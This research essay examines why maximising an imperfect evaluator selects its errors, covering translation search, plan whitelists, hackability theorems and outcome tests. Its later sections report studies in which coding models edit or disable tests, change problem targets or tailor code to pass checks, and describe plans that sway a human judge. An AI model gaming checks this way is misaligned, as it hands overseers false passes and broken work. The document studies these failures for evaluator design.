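| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for noise | Random errors in the simulator make the winning plan look better than it is |
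| Extremal | At extreme values, the measure and the goal no longer go together | Scraps of coloured paper score higher than any real flowers |
| Causal | An action changes the measure without changing the goal, or otherwise alters the link between them | In the simulation, the robot covers the camera with a photograph of five flowers |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | The robot cares only about its score and studies the simulator to find bugs |

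The optimizer's curse in its original form describes regressional error, which is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Turner and Baker's argument depends mainly on the extremal variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two kinds. In the first, the designer has fitted a simple model to ordinary cases, and the model becomes inaccurate far from them. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limit and the gauge reads too low. The formula that counts diamonds could fail in the first way, and the learned concept of diamond could fail in either. A plan that impairs the people judging it is closer to the causal variant, because those people are the measuring instrument.

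A search can find adversarial plans without an adversary. Brute-force search doesn't model the evaluator or try to fool it, yet it returns the plan that gains the most from the evaluator's errors. Grader-optimization adds an agent whose goal is the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant list such a case under the adversarial variant and call it a non-causal cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Someone gives an agent a goal tied to the measure, and the agent's own selection then makes the regressional and extremal errors worse. A designer who removes the agent's motive to deceive must still deal with extremal errors if the search covers the whole space.

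### Exact search in machine translation

In machine translation, researchers have measured a system that worked under a weak search and failed under a complete one. Neural translation systems of the late 2010s gave each possible translation a probability, and the standard method was to look for the most probable one. Here, a translation is a plan, its probability is the score, and its quality is the true value. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10^90 possible outputs of 20 pieces, so engineers relied on *beam search*, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few highest-scoring partial ones at each step.

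Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how to compute the true argmax. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only lose probability as it grows. Their algorithm starts with the score of a translation found by beam search and discards any partial translation that scores below the best complete one so far. The algorithm is too slow for practical use but guarantees the highest-scoring output. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test.

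The highest-scoring translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search had a BLEU score of 2.1, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten partial translations had a BLEU score of 30.3. It missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, including every sentence for which that translation was empty, so it never returned an empty output. The problem was worse for long sentences, and the empty string scored highest for almost every sentence of more than 40 word pieces. In three other systems, including a larger one that had been a strong competition entry, the empty string scored highest for between 26% and 48% of sentences.

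Stahlberg and Byrne also tried the equivalent of a filter, excluding every translation shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the translations the search then chose were between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source's length, so it had moved on to the next shortest outputs. A tighter constraint worked much better. On the 48% of the test set where they could run the experiment, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, slightly more than beam search's 37.0.

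Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, traced the preference to two details of training. The first was label smoothing, which makes a model less confident by reserving some probability for wrong words. In their German–English system without smoothing, a correct 20-word translation had a probability of about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 7,600 for the empty one. With smoothing, the figures were about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 12,000, so the empty translation became more likely. The second was that all sentences end with the same marker, which is so common that the model gives it some probability even before the first word. When Shi and colleagues trained the system with a different end marker for each sentence length, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They used a very wide beam of 512, not exact search, so they may have missed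 other flaws.

The use of an argmax could also be to blame. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for six language directions. The empty string appeared for between 3% and a third of the sentences, depending on the language and the test set, and then only about once in the 1,000 samples. A sentence has so many acceptable translations that each gets only a tiny probability, so a single bad output can be more probable than any one of them. Eikema and Aziz recommend choosing a translation that resembles the other samples, and an empty string would do badly by that standard.

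*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows with a calculation that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally likely good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten equally likely bad texts. Each bad text has a probability of 10^−13, about 10^17 times that of any good abstract. An argmax therefore always returns a bad text, while a random draw returns one only once in a trillion draws. The argmax would return a good abstract only if the bad texts' combined share fell below about 8 in 10^30.

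The effect also appeared in larger language models. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. It was empty for 16% of prompts with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. Other most probable responses from the larger models were bad in different ways, such as repeating the prompt. *MAP's not dead yet* reports more encouraging results for a translation model and a story model. Among outputs of a fixed length, up to 12 word pieces, the most probable ones were nearly always good if the length allowed a full sentence. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), concludes that ruling out specific defects may be a workable approach, since many of the larger models' most probable outputs are good too.

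Wide beams do less harm in tasks with few correct answers. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) found that wide beams lower quality in translation but not in grammar correction, where answers can vary less. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites a similar result for generating inflected forms of words. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists this drop in quality among the known limitations of beam search. But a moderately wider beam can help, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a beam of seven improved translations from English into roughly half of 124 languages.

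The translation case supports Turner and Baker on one point, that an evaluator can look good for years because the search is too weak to find its worst error. It is weaker evidence about how common such errors are in evaluators for plans. The translation scores measured how likely a text was rather than how good it was, so good translations scored lower merely because they had many alternatives. An evaluator that rates each plan's quality directly doesn't have this problem. The worst translation error was also easy to recognise once someone had found it, and a change in training removed most of it.

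### Premises of the argument

Turner and Baker assume an expressive plan space, an evaluator with exploitable errors, and a search strong enough to find them. They call a plan space expressive if the agent has several choices at each step and enough steps to make interesting things happen. They claim that a sufficiently capable planner would exploit evaluators even for goals as simple as planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, if it could search a large space of real-world plans. A tic-tac-toe program that can only place marks on the board has 255,168 possible games, and its designer can check the score of every one. A robot that could also speak to its opponent or the referee would have far more plans than anyone could check.

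A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* doubted that an open-ended task makes it easier to exploit an evaluator that only judges plans in the agent's head. Turner replied that more can happen in an open-ended world. A position in the video game Dota 2 that emotionally manipulates the person rating it is probably much harder to produce than a real situation that does so. This seems right about likelihood, but the empty translation is the shortest output a translation system can give, so serious errors can also occur in very simple outputs. A more expressive plan space makes exploitable errors more likely and harder to rule out, but anyone making the argument still has to show that they exist.

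The errors also have to be large enough for a bad plan to outscore every good one. If the highest-scoring adversarial plan scores 0.9 and the best good plan scores 0.98, even a complete search returns a good plan. Turner and Baker give reasons to expect larger errors, but they do not prove that every evaluator has them, so a designer would have to argue that her own evaluator does. Average accuracy isn't enough to decide this, because the result depends on whether the highest-scoring bad plan outscores the highest-scoring good one.

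The strength of the search matters most for machines that people could build, since none of them will score 10^100 plans. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans at a time, and he expects their errors to be fairly small. A commenter objected that people who search only a little still fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies, some of which they invent themselves, so harmful ideas cannot be very rare. Turner agreed that this raised his estimate of how common such ideas are, but said it did not affect his point about complete search. He is right, because a complete search finds the highest-scoring plan however rare it is. The estimate matters a lot for a limited search, though. A planner that draws a million random candidates has about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting an adversarial plan if one plan in a trillion is adversarial, but a 63% chance if one in a million is.

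Nobody has measured this share for real-world plans. A designer can still test a particular planner by running a much stronger search against the same evaluator in simulation and inspecting the highest-scoring plans by hand. If scores keep rising while the plans get worse, the search has reached the evaluator's errors. If she finds no such errors, that result applies only to searches up to the strength she tried. As *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out, the chance of an exploit depends on the main system's ability and computing power, so she would have to repeat the test each time the planner improved.

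## Listing the acceptable plans in advance

An evaluator can be useless for judging plans in general and still be safe to maximise. The correspondent who challenged Turner gave the deliberately silly example of an evaluator that scores only one plan above 0, which is to sit on a chair and chew bubble gum in one extremely specific way. A planner that takes the argmax will choose that plan. The correspondent accepted that the case was not typical, but could not see which assumption in Turner's argument excluded it.

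Turner agreed that he should have dealt with this, and mentioned that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had made a similar point some months earlier. He then gave his "current guess at the rule". Nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that searches over plans in the real world and chooses one that

- (a) the designers could not have specified themselves, and
- (b) does what they wanted.

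The gum plan meets condition (b) but not (a), so it is not a counterexample. Condition (a) has to mean that the designers could not have known which plan to write down, rather than that they were unable to write it, since the flower robot's designer can type any 100 actions she likes. The rule is also a claim about what people know how to do, not about what is possible. In his second essay, Turner grants that some evaluators would be safe to maximise over all plans, but he expects nobody to find one.

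### The score of a whitelist

Let W be the set of approved plans. The whitelist's score is an *indicator objective*, which gives 1 to the members of a set and 0 to everything else:

E(p) = 1 if p is in W, and 0 otherwise.

The *support* of the objective is the set of plans that score 1, which here is W. As long as the plan space contains at least one approved plan, the highest score is 1 and only approved plans get it, whether the space holds ten plans or 10^100. The evaluator scores a plan by comparing its actions with the list, one by one. It doesn't predict anything or judge quality, so an adversarial plan has nothing to exploit. A plan that would hypnotise a panel of judges scores 0 because it is not on the list.

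The evaluator still makes errors, because it gives 0 to excellent plans that nobody listed. But all of its errors on unlisted plans are either underestimates or harmless, and argmax selects for overestimates.

The planner needs a fixed default, such as standing still, for when the highest score is 0. This can happen if someone installs a new gripper with different commands, so that none of the approved plans is in the plan space any more. Every plan then scores 0, and an argmax that breaks ties at random could return any of them.

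If the list contains several plans, the designer may want a second evaluator, such as the robot's garden simulator, to choose among them. The optimizer's curse still applies, but its effect is much smaller. With 30 approved plans that are equally good, and simulator errors that are independent and normal, the simulator overrates the winner by about 2 standard deviations on average, compared with 21 for a search of the whole space. At most, a simulator error can lead the robot to carry out the worst of the approved plans.

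### What the designer has to supply

If the designer whitelists one plan, she supplies all 332 bits needed to single it out, and the search returns that plan. If she lists 32 plans, she supplies about 10,500 bits, and the planner adds at most five by choosing among them. A repetitive plan, such as one that begins by moving forward 40 times, may take fewer bits to specify, but she still supplies them. In any fixed language, fewer than one plan in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but the plans that people write are probably among those that can.

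With an ordinary evaluator, the designer writes a rule for scoring plans without knowing which plan will score highest, and uses search to find it. With a whitelist, the search can only return plans the designer has already listed, so a whitelist is useful mainly when the hard part is choosing among known plans, such as when the robot has to pick the approved route that suits today's weather.

A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay also pointed out that any function can be written as an argmax. One can compute f(x) by giving f(x) a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, then searching for the highest score. Described this way, a pocket calculator that multiplies 17 by 23 is searching all numbers for the one that scores 1, which is 391. But whoever writes the objective must already be able to compute the answer. Another participant replied that the standard objections to argmax do not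 carry over to systems described in this way. So the fact that a system can be described as an argmax is no evidence that it is dangerous.

Designers might list the plans they like from a machine's suggestions, which could include plans they would never have thought of. But their approval is then the evaluator, and the machine's search takes place before the list exists. If the machine chose its suggestions to win approval, the list may already contain adversarial plans, and the final argmax will treat them like any others.

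### Sparse rules and complete lists

Turner attributed the safety of a whitelist to its support being hardcoded and sparse. Sparseness alone gives no protection. Suppose the designer stores a 256-bit hash of her approved plan instead of the plan itself. A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, and is built so that changing a single action in the plan produces an unrelated string. The evaluator gives 1 to every plan with the approved hash and 0 to all others.

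This rule accepts only about one plan in 10^77. But there are about 2^332 plans and only 2^256 hashes, so on average about 2^76 plans, or nearly 10^23, share each hash. A complete search finds every plan with the approved hash, and they all score 1. If the planner breaks ties at random, its chance of picking the plan the designer approved is about one in 10^23. Most of the others are presumably aimless flailing, but the designer has never seen any of them.

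Any machine people could build would be very unlikely to find an unapproved match. For a well-designed hash function, nobody knows a much faster method than trying one input after another. Even a billion billion tries every second since the Big Bang would give about a 4 in 10^42 chance of success. The hash therefore works as well as the list against a limited search.

A longer hash would protect against even a complete search. With 512 bits, the expected number of unapproved plans that share the approved hash is about 10^−54, so the rule almost certainly accepts only the approved plan. But if the designer later doubles the robot's plan length to 200 steps, about 2^152 plans share each 512-bit hash, and a complete search would find unapproved plans that the rule accepts. If the evaluator instead compares plans with a list action by action, the protection is equally good at any plan length.

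A rule can also be safe without being sparse. The designer of the tic-tac-toe program could check every possible game and approve nearly all of them, and the rule would still be safe because she had checked every plan it accepts.

### Finite sets of policies

A theory of *reward hacking*, in which optimizing an imperfect reward function leads to poor results by the true one, also distinguishes between small and large sets of options. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with policies instead of plans. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment, so it can adapt and can involve chance. Its value J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

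J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher value under one never lowers the value under the other. This is trivially true if one function gives every policy the same value, or if both rank all the policies in the same order. The interesting question is whether any other pairs of reward functions are unhackable.

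Whether whitelist scores are hackable depends on the set of plans considered. Suppose plan A picks five flowers, plan B picks four and plan C picks none, and the designer has whitelisted only A. The true values are 5, 4 and 0, and the whitelist scores are 1, 0 and 0. On these three plans the scores are unhackable, because they never reverse the true order and only tie B with C. If the robot can also toss a coin to choose between A and C, that plan picks 2.5 flowers and scores 0.5 on average, so it scores higher than B but is worth less. Allowing random choices therefore makes the scores hackable, although a complete search would still return A.

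Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains every small variation of some policy's action probabilities, then only the trivial cases are unhackable. This result covers the set of all stochastic policies, the policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and those that are nearly but not quite deterministic. The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless exactly the same changes in those frequencies raise the value under both reward functions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other.

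For any finite set of policies and any reward function, their theorem guarantees that a second, non-trivial reward function exists that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with the first. They find it by gradually changing the original reward function into its opposite and stopping where the ranking first changes. At that point, some policies have become tied, but no pair has swapped places.

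*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. A set of two policies, A and B, shows why. Suppose A scores higher than B under the true reward. If a second reward function also scores A higher, the two functions are equivalent. If it scores B higher, they are hackable, and if it scores A and B equally, it is trivial.

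The theorem for finite sets also applies to the flower robot's 10^100 plans, but it guarantees only that a harmless imperfect objective exists, not that the designer has written one. The proof constructs that objective from the true reward function, which she doesn't have. A short list is safer because she can inspect every plan on it.

Conversely, argmax can succeed even when a pair of reward functions is hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3, but its designers give it a reward of 1 for each room. The two reward functions are a hackable pair because the robot's reward favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward favours the kitchen. Yet both rate cleaning all three rooms highest, so a complete search does what the designers want.

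Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, partly because it counts errors in both directions. They worry much less about a complex behaviour with a low score and a high true value, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A whitelist makes this kind of error whenever it omits a plan better than one on the list. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and whichever policy is optimal for the current proxy reward. This set is therefore not a whitelist, and a proof about it cannot assume that a designer has inspected both policies.

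Designers who reward a robot step by step may be unable to reproduce a whitelist's scores. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. Any reward function that gives three of these policies the same value also gives it to the fourth, so none can give one policy 1 and the other three 0. A designer can still make an approved policy the best one by giving a reward of 0 for each action it would take and −1 for any other. But the other policies' scores then differ from one another, and a limited search may stop at a policy that departs from the approved one only once, at a moment when it matters.

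### Wrong predictions about approved plans

A whitelist guarantees that the robot will attempt an approved plan, but the plan may not work. The designer may have listed a route past the shed before somebody left a wheelbarrow there. If she thought of a few plans and listed them all, her misjudgements are no larger than usual, because nobody selected the plans for how good they looked. If she considered 100 plans and listed only the most promising one, she has run a small argmax herself, so she will tend to overrate her choice.

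She may also rely on a model that predicts what her plans will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to models, calling a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. As with rewards, exploitability is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open set, apart from trivial cases. For finite sets, the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee that a harmless imperfect model exists, and leaves open which finite sets allow one. So shortening the list does not ensure that an imperfect model will rank the remaining plans correctly.

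The paper does give a guarantee for models that are accurate enough. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to the same event after one step. Then no pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders by more than ε in both the model and reality, provided that the planning horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

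The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. If the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step's full reward, ε is 1 and the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with one-step errors of up to 1% is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, one-step errors can be at most about 0.01%.

This is a worst-case bound, so a less accurate model may still rank a particular set of plans correctly. It applies to every set of policies, so keeping the list short doesn't change it. A short list still helps the designer because she can try out every plan on it in the garden.

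### A boundary around approved examples

Yudkowsky suggested a compromise between a list and an open search, in which the planner stays within a conservative boundary around examples that people have approved. The examples can be instances of the goal, such as objects that count as flowers, or strategies for reaching it. The planner can still return something new, but it searches a much smaller space, which is less likely to contain serious errors.

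How much smaller depends on how far the boundary extends. Suppose the robot may use any plan that differs from one approved plan in a limited number of its 100 actions. The last column of the table is based on the earlier example's assumption that one plan in 10^12 is adversarial.

| Actions that may differ | Plans inside the boundary | Expected adversarial plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 9 in 10^10 |
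| 2 | 401,851 | 4 in 10^7 |
| 3 | 118 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^10 |

A designer could inspect all 901 plans in the first row, but the boundary would then be a whitelist again. With three changes, she can no longer check every plan, but there are good odds that none is adversarial if the assumed share is right. With ten, the same share gives a complete search tens of billions of adversarial plans to choose from, though the share may well be lower near an approved plan than in the space as a whole.

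Yudkowsky himself raised the main objection, which is that a powerful search may find the flaws in any imperfect definition of "conservative", just as it finds flaws in any other objective. For example, counting changed actions is a poor measure of similarity, because one wrong turn at the start can send the robot through the neighbour's fence while the other 99 actions stay the same. The designer could instead require the predicted results to be similar, but then she depends on the model that makes the predictions. Any measure of similarity is a kind of evaluator, and it has to be right about every unchecked plan inside the boundary.

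## Testing outcomes instead of listing plans

A designer who wants flowers rarely cares which plan produces them. Instead of listing plans, she can use an *outcome test*, a pass/fail rule for judging a plan's predicted or observed result. For the flower robot, the test could give a plan 1 if five flowers end up in the basket and 0 otherwise. As with a whitelist, every plan in some set S then scores 1 and all others score 0.

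The designer of a whitelist writes down the members of the set S one by one, so its support is *enumerated*. An outcome test has a *computed* support, because the designer writes a condition and S contains every plan that meets it, whether or not anyone has looked at that plan.

Turner says the whitelist's "protection will evaporate" if designers want to verify good outcomes that they could not have brought about themselves. His example is picking five flowers. The designers know perfectly well what that means, he adds, but he sees the problem as grader-optimization, because the agent aims at the designers' evaluation.

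A designer wants a computed support because it can contain plans she could not have written, but for the same reason she cannot vouch for the plans in it. Some outcome tests are still safe. Suppose she asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. She may not know the numbers (83 and 97), but any pair that passes the test is correct, because the test and the goal are the same condition. Proof checkers work similarly. For plans in a garden, the test and the goal can differ, so a plan that passes may not achieve the goal.

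### Three ways for a bad plan to pass

Let o(p) be the result plan p would actually have, and ô(p) the result the robot's model predicts. The test T scores each result 1 or 0. A planner that scores plans before acting has only the prediction, so it gives p the score T(ô(p)).

A plan can pass the test because of a wrong prediction, so that T(ô(p)) = 1 but T(o(p)) = 0. For instance, the model predicts five picked flowers, but the real stems bend without breaking and the basket stays empty.

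The test can also define the goal incorrectly, even when the prediction is right. Then T(o(p)) = 1, but the designer would reject the result if she saw all of it. For example, the basket may contain five flowers, as predicted, but they come from the neighbour's garden.

Finally, a plan can influence whoever or whatever judges the result. Suppose a gardener judges the result by saying yes or no, and the plan includes an argument that four flowers and a bud count as five. The argument persuades her to say yes without changing what is in the basket. She would have said no if she had looked in the basket without hearing the argument.

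These errors need different remedies. Carrying out the plan once in a fenced garden exposes a wrong prediction, but it won't show what the plan does to the neighbour's flowers if the fenced garden has no neighbour. A designer can correct a wrong concept by adding conditions to the test, if she thinks of them. To prevent the plan from influencing the judge, she has to keep the judge away from it, for example by showing the gardener only the basket. Judging observed results instead of predicted ones removes prediction errors, but the robot has already acted by then and may have influenced the judge.

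### The odds among passing plans

Suppose that one plan in 10^14 really picks the flowers, and one in 10^12 only passes the test. The robot's 10^100 plans then include 10^86 good plans and 10^88 bad ones that all score 1. If the planner breaks the tie at random, the chance that it picks a good plan is

10^86 / (10^86 + 10^88) = 1/101,

or about 1%. The size of the plan space cancels out. If g is the share of plans that are good and pass, and b is the share that are bad and pass, the chance is g / (g + b). This test is very strict, since it rejects all but about one plan in a trillion, and still 99% of the plans it accepts are bad.

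| Plans that really pick the flowers | Plans that only pass the test | Chance that a random passing plan is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 10^12 | 1% |
| 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 10^14 | 50% |
| 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 10^16 | 99% |
| 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^16 | 1% |
| 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in a million |

To raise the share of passing plans that are good from 1% to 99%, the designer has to eliminate all but one in 10,000 of the bad ones. If she then sets a harder task, for which good plans are 10,000 times rarer, the share falls back to 1%.

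The number of actions a plan needs could explain such shares. Suppose the robot can pick the flowers with 14 particular actions at the start, and its other 86 actions don't matter. One plan in 10^14 begins that way. A trick that takes 12 particular actions appears in one plan in 10^12. Each action saved makes a method ten times as common, so a random choice among passing plans favours the shortest way to pass. Turner and Baker similarly expect most plans with the top score to use whichever way of fooling the evaluator takes the fewest actions.

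An outcome test also caps the score at 1, which helps a little. If the evaluator counted flowers without a limit, argmax would always choose a plan that gets 40 scraps of coloured paper counted as flowers over one that picks five real ones. With the cap, the two plans tie, so argmax no longer favours the adversarial one, but most of the plans that pass the test are still adversarial. A satisficing planner, which draws plans at random and accepts the first one above a threshold, is just as likely to end up with an adversarial plan.

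Wrong rejections also matter more for an outcome test than for a whitelist, which loses only the good plans it omits. If an outcome test wrongly rejects nine out of ten good plans and still accepts all the bad ones, the chance of a good choice falls from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI found that tests in software projects can reject correct solutions because developers wrote them to check one specific change.

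Searching for longer doesn't make a passing plan more likely to be good either. A planner that draws random plans until one passes needs about 10^12 draws, and the plan it finds is good about 1% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. The model's accuracy cannot exceed the probability that a passing program is correct, however many programs it writes.

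They measured that probability on two collections of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the filter and a much larger set to decide which programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the filter, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger one, even with unlimited tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced the link between accuracy and false passes on both collections and on a third.

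Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Even with free computing, the best number was often below ten. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. In the flower example, if a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, a random passing plan has an expected value of about 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the best number of attempts is zero.

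### A checklist for evaluators

Four questions help a designer find out whether she has the protection of a whitelist:

1. Is the support enumerated or computed?
2. Has somebody examined each member?
3. Does the score depend on a prediction or a judge?
4. Can the planner reach plans the designer never considered?

| Evaluator | Support | Each member examined? | Prediction or judge? | Unconsidered plans within reach? |
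|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 30 approved plans | Enumerated | Yes | No | Yes, but they score 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe rule, every game checked | Computed | Yes | No | No |
| Short hash of one approved plan | Computed | No | No | Only with an enormous search |
| Five flowers in a simulation | Computed | No | Prediction | Yes |
| A gardener approves the basket | Computed | No | Judge | Yes |
| Automatic tests of a program | Computed | No | Judge (the test code) | Yes |

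The second question matters most, because a rule is as safe as a list if someone has checked every plan it accepts, as with tic-tac-toe. If nobody has checked them all, the answer to the third question shows which errors to look for, and the answer to the fourth shows whether the planner could exploit them.

When S is too large to examine, the designer can examine a random sample of the passing plans that her planner produces. If 1% of those plans were bad, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no bad plans, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Finding none in a sample that size is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% are bad. The estimate holds only for that planner, and it assumes that she can recognise a bad plan.

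### Wrong programs that pass

Computer programming provides the most evidence on outcome tests. Programmers write unit tests, which run code and check its results. AI companies use these tests to train and grade coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs on their own. The agent's changes to the code are the plan, which scores 1 if the code passes the tests. Because the tests run the code instead of predicting what it will do, prediction errors matter little. The remaining errors come from tests that check too little and agents that interfere with the tests.

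In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the first error using sets. B(T₀) is the behaviour the tests check, and B(P) is the behaviour the task description requires. A passing program can be wrong anywhere in B(P) \ B(T₀), the required behaviour that the tests don't check. They searched this gap by having an AI auditor study each passing attempt and write new tests for requirements the attempt seemed to miss. A new test counted against the attempt only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second AI agreed that the task required the tested behaviour.

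Of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed such a test. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 problems from real software projects, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which contributed only 28 attempts. On three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also had an AI look for gaps before seeing any attempts. The tests it wrote from the task alone caught only 13% of the attempts that the full audit rejected.

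The share of passing programs judged bad depends heavily on the standard. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Yao and colleagues reject 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that an AI review judged only 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE programs (0.9%) to be wrong. The samples and criteria differ, and both audits relied on AI reviewers. Human reviewers can be stricter. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that project maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the passing SWE-bench Verified solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers presumably want a change to do more than fix the problem. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback.

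Rajan's audit also shows that a stronger search finds more bad programs that pass the tests. He asked AI models to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing program that behaved differently from the reference fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models faced the same tests, so the increase came from the stronger model's search and not from weaker tests. Not all of these programs are clearly wrong. The difference showed up on a case mentioned in the problem description on only 8.2% of the tasks for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

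### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. No honest solution can pass, so g is zero and every pass is a violation. Each version of the benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter ones from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

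On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer. Some models mostly influenced the judge by editing the tests, while others left the tests alone and tailored their programs to them.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the set-up had large effects:

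- On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose instruction and 1% with one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. For o3, the same strict instruction lowered the rate from over 85% to 33%.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them prevented editing and left the other methods available.
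- When the models could give up and ask for a human, GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates measure how often a model breaks the specification when it would otherwise fail, not the share of bad passes on ordinary tasks, where it can also succeed honestly. They also show that the same test can be nearly safe or nearly useless, depending on what the model can see and on its instructions.

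Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally cheated more, though within the Claude family the newer models cheated less than an older one. Stroebl and colleagues, however, had found that false passes became rarer as models improved. The two results are compatible. When a model writes independent attempts and a filter keeps whatever passes, most false passes are probably honest mistakes, and better programmers make fewer of them. An agent that can read the tests, see which ones it failed and try again can also deliberately write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

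### Training on the test's verdict

Training makes the problem worse when the test's verdict is the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which this can be measured exactly. The model has to combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, and it can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 if the expression reaches the original target and uses each number once.

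OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these cheated, so a random passing solution was good almost 99% of the time. They then trained smaller models on these solutions and applied reinforcement learning on new problems, with passing the test as the main reward. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems, so at most 4% of its passing solutions can have been good. Because training had changed the source of the candidates, a pass on the same kind of test now nearly always meant a bad solution.

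Of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone, six never learned to cheat and got better at the arithmetic, though all eight could have used the loophole. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on the contaminated solutions. Among the models that did cheat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the check in the test file, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target in the problem file to a number it could reach. Changing the target worked because the test compared the answer with whatever target the problem file contained.

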